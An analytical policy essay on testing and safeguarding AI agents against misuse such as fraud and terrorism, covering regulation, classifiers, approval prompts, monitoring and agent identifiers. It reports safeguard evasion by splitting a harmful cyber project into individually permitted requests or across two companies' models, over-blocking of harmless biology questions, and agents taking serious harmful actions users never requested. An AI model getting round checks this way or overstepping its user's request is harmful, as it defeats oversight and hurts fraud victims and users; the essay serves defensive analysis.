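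Financial crime isn't one of the framework's categories, so OpenAI tested it outside the framework. ChatGPT agent correctly refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. An earlier OpenAI agent refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks. Human testers focused on biology and prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim.

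### Rules for powerful models and rules for content

Laws reinforce the separation because some apply to powerful models and others to online content. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is for companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs has to identify severe risks, test for them before release and decide whether they are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers these standards far more demanding than current industry practice.

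ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that the Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public safety, security and fundamental rights. Terrorism using ordinary weapons could in principle come under these broader headings, but a company would first have to conclude that its model created a systemic risk of it.

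The Code covers agents indirectly, through the developers of the models inside them. Its safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but it says developers should also consider the software into which others may build their models. It also lists a model's affordances, or what its set-up allows it to do, among the possible triggers for new tests. The chapter doesn't apply to a small company that builds an agent around somebody else's model, though other parts of the AI Act may.

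The Code may also influence which agent tests developers run. Anthropic's framework for complying with the Code and a Californian law sets two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the higher one if it can build trust, change people's beliefs, and run a deceptive campaign from beginning to end with less than 10% human oversight. The simulated influence campaigns test for this. Anthropic's card has no similar threshold for fraud or terrorism, which are not among the four risks the Code names.

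Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses on content. It requires search engines and services on which people share material to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the regulator Ofcom, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases to produce its answers, and it can't generate pornography. If someone posts a chatbot's text on social media, the platform has the same duties as it would for human writing.

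An agent that searches several websites might come under the Act as a search service, but the Act's search duties would do little about the emails it sends or the payments it makes. In the fake conference example, a social media platform would have duties concerning the swindler's posts. Under the EU Code, the model's developer would consider a fraud of that kind only if it amounted to a systemic risk. Neither set of rules would require anyone to look at the fraud as a whole.

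Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), ministers can also address the use of these services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which include terrorism and fraud. Rules on such use could apply to what people do with an agent as well as to what it writes.

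As of June 2026, however, Osborne Clarke thought the new law had only laid the groundwork. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use its powers through secondary legislation, which needs less parliamentary time than a new act. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says in the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would need their own rules and that the Act is already too prescriptive. Agents would probably need even more tailored rules, because most of the Act's duties concern what users see.

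### Reasons to keep the tests apart

Chatbots and agents fail in different ways. Models refuse less often when they have tools, so a good chat score is not enough to judge an agent. Chat tests are also easy enough to repeat in many languages, whereas a realistic agent test may take months of work to build an imitation network or social media platform. If developers had to run every test both ways, they would probably run fewer tests.

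The remedies also differ. The safety instructions on Anthropic's website raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless replies from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting the share of harmful replies by a factor of about eleven. Those instructions wouldn't affect a scammer who builds his own scaffold. A limit on an agent's payments could stop it from moving stolen money but wouldn't affect the quality of a chatbot's fraudulent letters. A single combined score would hide which problem a developer needs to fix.

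These are good reasons to run separate tests, but they don't prevent developers from considering the results together.

### When one plan crosses the boundary

Strictly separate assessment is hardest to defend when one person uses both a chatbot and an agent. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's ordinary chats a new release of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July release in two other products, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. A subscriber could therefore plan a project with one version of the model and carry it out with another. Testing each version only in its own product wouldn't show what someone could do with both.

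Even within a single product, a harmful purpose can be spread across several conversations. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for Anthropic and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic found that ten of them consisted of requests that its policy allowed individually. These requests did not reveal the overall aim to the model, and its safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Four of the ten sessions ended with a working attack on test software, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

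Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. But the example shows that a company can apply its rules correctly to every request and still miss the larger project behind them. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations, and has tested it on chats about self-harm and violence. A natural next step would be to test it on a plan that moves from chat to an agent.

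### One fraud, assessed both ways

Suppose the swindler sends 2,000 invitations to his fake conference, answers 120 questions and issues 20 invoices for £300 each. Everyone who receives an invoice pays, so he makes £6,000.

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI agent to invite people to a conference that doesn't exist, and the agent sends 2,140 messages. A content assessment examines those messages. If the fraudster openly asks a chatbot for a fraudulent invitation, the assessment should show whether the model refuses. But if he describes the conference as real, nearly every message will look like honest business. A grader might object to five of them for making exaggerated promises, giving the model a harmless response rate of 99.8% even though the fraud succeeded. The messages don't show that the conference is fake or what the agent did between them, such as building the website and recording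 payments.

An agentic assessment gives the whole project to an agent in a simulation and checks a list of ten steps. If the agent completes nine but can't move the money out of reach, a strict test records a failure, even though a real swindler might do the last step himself in an hour. The checklist also gives the same mark to a convincing invitation and an absurd one, as long as the agent sends it. A content assessment is better at telling them apart because a grader can judge how persuasive the writing is.

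Neither method shows whether real people would pay. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the higher manipulation threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because other Claude models had played the audience. A fraud simulation with artificial customers would have the same weakness.

A reviewer who saw the agent's complete trajectory might notice that it had sold places at a conference for months with no record of anyone booking a hall. No single message would reveal this. The missing booking is an important clue but not proof of fraud, because an honest organiser could have booked the hall by telephone, and the reviewer would need to ask. Tests that openly tell the agent to commit fraud can't show whether a model or a reviewer would notice such a clue.

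The severe-risk frameworks would not cover this fraud for a different reason, which is that it is too small. Even a thousand such conferences would earn only £6 million and hurt 20,000 people, far less harm than the catastrophes that the frameworks address.

### Ordinary terrorism between the categories

Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap*, an analysis for the research network GNET, that terrorism with familiar weapons has a similar problem. He reviewed the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as potential users of weapons such as chemical or biological ones. The system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and the one for Claude Mythos 5 includes it as a test scenario. Heath found no similar language in the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

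Governments have a similar gap. Heath found no distinct category for terrorism in the EU Code or in the UK AI Security Institute's work on criminal misuse. A proposed American law would require annual reports to Congress for six years on terrorists' use of AI, but wouldn't require developers to test anything. Of the public bodies he examined, only the EU's AI Office has real power to enforce rules on models, and it doesn't oversee terrorism as a specific AI risk.

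Specialised tests of AI misuse for terrorism have mostly assessed chatbot content. Heath names two academic studies that preceded Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, one with 2,250 requests to five platforms and the other with 3,840 prompts. Both tested models' responses to prompts, and neither has become a regular exercise.

Heath's description of the documents is convincing, and the US government's covert test, in which four chatbots all produced feasible attack plans, suggests that the gap has practical consequences. But companies can still test for a harm that has no category. Two weeks after Heath's article appeared, OpenAI reported on how GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with violent attacks when acting as an agent. That test examined the model's behaviour. A framework category would also require OpenAI to measure how much the model could help an attacker and to decide how much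 help was too much.

Developers also have a reason to limit their severe-risk frameworks to catastrophes, since adding every serious crime might draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities. Heath's best answer is that terrorism cuts across several existing categories, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. That supports combining the existing results, but it doesn't show that ordinary terrorism needs its own threshold. He also relies on the view that AI makes terrorist groups considerably more effective, and the evidence for that is mixed.

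Heath recommends regular tests focused on terrorism, permanent specialist staff in public bodies and a system for sharing intelligence about misuse. He tests for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that helps clients act on such tests, so he knows the field well but could benefit if regular testing were adopted. Sharing intelligence may be the most useful of the three measures against agent misuse. GIFCT's members already share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos, but an agent that finds recruits or keeps a plan up to date may never produce a file that matches one. Companies would need to share patterns of behaviour instead.

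In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) also want AI companies and social media platforms to exchange warning signs routinely, with contributions from researchers and people who work to prevent violence. An AI company might see an agent create accounts and write posts, while a platform sees only the accounts and their audience. By sharing this information, they could recognise a campaign that neither would have identified alone. Czerwinsky and Macdonald suggest building on existing groups such as GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

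They also advise developers to run tests specific to particular kinds of extremist and to publish the results in system cards. In the first part of their series for the research network VOX-Pol, they describe how differently these groups use the same image tools. Jihadists' AI images largely avoid gore and human faces and favour symbols such as lions and horses, whereas the extreme right turns past attackers into jokes. A general test for violent content could therefore miss both kinds of image.

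These examples concern propaganda, so they are better evidence for making content tests more specific than for doing the same with agent tests. But the same reasoning probably applies to agents, since a lone plotter and an organised group would give them different tasks. Czerwinsky and Macdonald distinguish four categories: jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks that pursue violence for its own sake. Testing each in both chat and agent settings would take eight sets of scenarios per language, so developers would have to decide which combinations matter most.

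## Which design choices and safeguards limit the misuse of agents?

Tests can show that an agent would help run a fake conference, but they don't prevent it from doing so. The developer can train the model to decline, the company that hosts the agent can monitor what it does, and a bank can refuse the scammer an account. These measures differ most in who controls them. A limit that the user can switch off mainly protects the user from mistakes, so restraining a malicious user requires a limit that someone else controls.

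### Training and filters

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. An agent also needs training on harmful requests that involve tools, because refusals learned in conversation often don't carry over to tool use. The training also needs to include harmless tasks that use the same tools, or the agent may learn to decline those too, for example by refusing any task that involves a payment.

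Safeguards have had uneven results so far. In a May 2026 study described by TechInformed, eight leading models received both harmless and malicious web security tasks. Six almost never refused, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to a meaningful degree. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra have improved on their predecessors in their developers' own tests.

Developers can also add classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the classifiers set to block such requests, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of offensive cyber tasks, though nobody tried to get round the safeguards. In a separate exercise, outside testers spent over 1,000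 hours looking for a general way round the safeguards and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that any developer can rule such methods out, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect the misuse first.

The classifiers also caught harmless requests. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at launch they covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with everyday questions about things like lab results. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% cut in false alarms from the cybersecurity safeguards. Neither figure shows whether the narrower filters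 catch as much misuse as the old ones did.

### Permissions, approval and budgets

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its job requires. The conference organiser's agent might be able to read her calendar and write to venues, but not open her personal files. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls the opposite "excessive agency" and attributes it to agents having more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to begin with small pilots, restrict what agents can access and avoid long-lived credentials.

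Safeguards need to limit how an agent uses its tools as well as which tools it has. Claire Lebarz, chief technology officer of the company Malt, told TechInformed that the danger usually lies in the details of a tool call rather than the choice of tool. An agent with permission to send email could send an invitation or a confidential file, so useful permissions also specify recipients and amounts. Such restrictions take work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent, as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

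Another safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professionals, who worked through a coding session without knowing what the study measured. During the session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it, whereas an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Using both safeguards would have stopped only six more commands than the automated check alone.

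The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. But records of ordinary use also suggest that people stop reading approval requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions, most of which are presumably safe, yet they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Asking users about a few consequential decisions may work better than asking about everything. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, rather than approval of each action, the default for many subscribers.

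Requiring approval would not stop a malicious user, even if he checked every action carefully, because he would only be checking that the agent was doing what he wanted. An honest organiser can spot a wrong date, but the swindler's agent is doing exactly what he ordered, so a clearer warning wouldn't help. Approval does slow him down. At ten seconds per message, approving 2,140 messages would take about six hours, which is tolerable for a fraud that earns £6,000.

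The automated check has a similar limit, because it partly assesses whether an action matches the user's intention. Among sessions that Anthropic had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These figures exclude harm that the user asked for, so they are evidence about accidents and misbehaviour. Approval restrains misuse only when someone other than the user gives it, such as a second employee who has to sign off payments.

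Limits on run time and spending can restrain a malicious user if the provider sets them. Agents with larger budgets got further through the UK institute's simulated intrusions, so a cap could stop some attacks partway. A $100 limit would have interrupted GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through the hardest simulation, though not its fastest run. It would also interrupt honest users' long jobs, which providers compete to make cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made it 75% cheaper to reuse information a model has already processed, which should reduce the cost of long-running agents. A provider could compromise by giving new accounts small budgets and raising them as it learns how customers use their agents.

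### What the provider can see

A provider can review a whole trajectory, or several sessions from one account, and notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single request, such as the missing venue booking in the conference fraud. This visibility helped Anthropic uncover the 2025 espionage campaign, which ran largely through its own product. Such reviews require records. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. The company says that it doesn't train new models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

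Because misuse is rare, even accurate software can flag far more innocent customers than criminals. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are criminals, and software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A second, independent review with the same accuracy would leave 81 criminals and about 100 innocent customers flagged, so suspending them all automatically would still punish more innocent customers than guilty ones. A provider can reserve suspension for cases that a person has examined, and respond to weaker suspicions with a milder measure, such as switching the customer to a less capable model.

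A person whose account is suspended may open another. Identity checks make that harder and let a provider give more access to people it has reason to trust. OpenAI has offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access for cybersecurity, with stronger verification and account controls for the most permissive level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which anyone can use Fable but organisations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity or biology.

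These programmes reduce the harm that strict safeguards do to legitimate specialists. But as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out, they also give AI companies new power to help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A large security firm can probably prove its identity easily, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder. Verification also can't show what a trusted customer will do next.

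### Identifying agents and sharing warnings

The bank that receives the swindler's payments has no access to his agent's trajectory and may not know that an agent is involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers to give outside organisations more information. An identifier would stay with an agent across services and carry details such as who runs it, which model it uses and what it has permission to do. A registry would confirm that the identifier is genuine and still valid.

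In their invented example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. When the agent starts requesting patients' old insurance records, the insurer sees that this exceeds the agent's stated permissions, blocks it and contacts the hospital, which discovers that somebody has hijacked the agent. The swindler's case would be less clear-cut, because his agent might accurately declare permission to send invitations and then do exactly that. An identifier would be more useful afterwards, when the police want to know who was responsible.

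Identifiers only help if agents carry them and other services can read them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would begin with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, where regulators could require or subsidise identifiers. They expect most agents on attackers' own computers to have none. But if most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a missing one would at least be a reason to look more closely.

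Banks, platforms and suppliers can also check the identity of the person behind an agent, whichever model it uses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending banks' existing identity rules to cover the link between an agent and the person responsible for it. The evidence for such checks is indirect but encouraging, because criminals in the published cases still needed people to turn stolen data into money. Payment checks therefore apply at a stage that agents haven't taken over.

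Identifiers are one part of a broader plan that Mittelsteadt and colleagues published in May 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They call it "detection-in-depth", because they expect no single method or organisation to see enough of an agent's attack. It has four other parts:

- decoy computer systems that attract attacking agents, so that defenders can study how they behave
- AI tools that sort and interpret security alerts, which could become too numerous for human analysts
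- a common format for alerts about agents, so that one company can act quickly on another's warning
- an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI companies, cloud hosts and similar businesses would combine their information and coordinate their response.

The exchange would address a real weakness, because existing bodies for sharing cyber threats often cover a single industry or country, while agents could attack many at once. The case for the plan rests partly on Lohn's calculation about the value of better detection. But defenders would first have to get better at detecting agents, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that research on how to do this has barely begun. The plan is also designed for cyberattacks, and monitoring a company's network would not detect a recruiter's friendly messages to a teenager.

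### Should agents be allowed to contact strangers?

In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Kenneth Yeo proposes prohibiting agents from making first contact with people, whatever the purpose. He hopes this would prevent or at least delay automated recruitment by extremists. Lawmakers would ban unsolicited outreach by agents and the use of invented identities, platforms would verify that a human is behind each account, and developers would prevent agents from opening social media accounts or impersonating people.

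The rule would be simple to apply, because a platform would only have to decide whether an agent had sent a message unasked, not whether the message was extremist. It would also cover the swindler's 2,000 invitations. But it would ban the emails that the honest organiser's agent sent to three halls when it began its work.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge such rules, though it doesn't discuss Yeo's. It starts from the principle that people should normally be able to delegate to an agent whatever they are entitled to do online themselves. A restriction should address a concrete risk, use the least restrictive means that works, and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. By this standard, a total ban on first contact looks too broad. Governments could instead require agents to say what they are and whom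 they represent, forbid false identities and limit how many strangers an agent may approach. Yeo's ban on invented identities would meet the standard much more easily, since an honest organiser has little use for a false identity.

Terrorists wouldn't obey either version, so the effect would depend on checks by platforms and developers. Those checks would also reduce privacy. Yeo proposes linking online accounts to real people, whereas Pattison and colleagues want agents to be able to prove that somebody has authorised them without revealing who, at least on sites that people can visit anonymously.

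### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how the benefits and risks for each change as an agent gains autonomy. Some benefits grow, such as helpfulness, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. These changes are greatest at full autonomy. Below that level, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond any preset limits, so it could cause breaches that its developers did not foresee.

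*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds that full autonomy has risks but no clear benefit. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the rush to full autonomy is premature and that systems in which people and agents work together should come first.

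Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help correct human error, and that a sufficiently general AI might help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents pose serious dangers, but think the more pressing question is what agents should be allowed to do, now that companies are investing so heavily in them. They defend only agents that act within a user's authority, carry verified credentials and have a duty to serve that user.

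It is also hard to say where full autonomy begins. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers agents that adjust their own objectives when two goals conflict. Doing so within set bounds requires less than full autonomy, but according to the paper, the difference may be very small. Coding agents raise the same difficulty because they already write and run new code every day. If that alone made them fully autonomous, a ban would cover some of the most widely used agents. The ban could instead apply only to agents without preset limits, but its scope would then depend on how tight the limits had to be to exempt an agent.

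A ban on fully autonomous agents would probably do more to prevent accidents and loss of control than misuse. In the known cyberattacks, people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Similarly, a scammer can read every message before his agent sends it and still defraud people. Requiring a person to stay involved would, however, limit how many frauds he could run at once.

### Open-weight models and divided work

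Many of these measures depend on a company running the model and overseeing its use. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that oversight.

| Measure | Malicious user of a company's agent | Malicious user running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Prevents some misuse | The user can remove it |
| Permissions and approval | Help only if somebody else sets them | No outside control |
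| Provider's filters, review and suspension | Can block or expose a project | Absent |
| Agent identifiers | Help to trace the user | Usually absent, which may itself raise suspicion |
| Checks by banks, platforms and suppliers | Still apply | Still apply |

Provider safeguards remain worthwhile while the best models are closed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack in which an open-weight model did the simpler preparatory work, but the attacker still needed a closed model, Claude, for the harder stages. Open-weight models reach similar capabilities within months, however, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company gave its strongest model first to the organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had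 anything similar. No comparable fix would protect people from fraud or recruitment.

Users can weaken review by splitting a harmful project between different companies' models, even when every model is closed. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, two models working together succeeded at a set of malicious coding tasks 43% of the time, compared with 3% when used separately. To recognise such a project, the companies would have to share information about customers whom neither has good reason to suspect, and sharing more would also reveal more about their other customers.

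### Privacy and legitimate users

Data protection law generally requires organisations to keep no more personal information than they need, but investigators may not know what they need until months later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their own proposal, since detailed records of agents' identities could breach such rules. The records could also reveal how a business works. Anthropic has announced a system for business customers that keeps monitoring data in storage the customer controls, and Axios reports that Anthropic still expects to be able to police misuse. This will be hardest when the customer who controls the data is also the suspect.

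Platform checks can also harm legitimate users by blocking their agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy can now afford, such as negotiating a price or challenging an unfair charge. Most platforms can block agents almost as they please, often without telling the user, and may claim to be preventing fraud when they want to keep out a competitor. Platforms may also have good reasons to block agents. In March 2026, an agent built on Claude began to edit and create Wikipedia articles, and volunteer reviewers soon banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider that ban compatible with their principles because many such agents could quickly overwhelm the volunteers.
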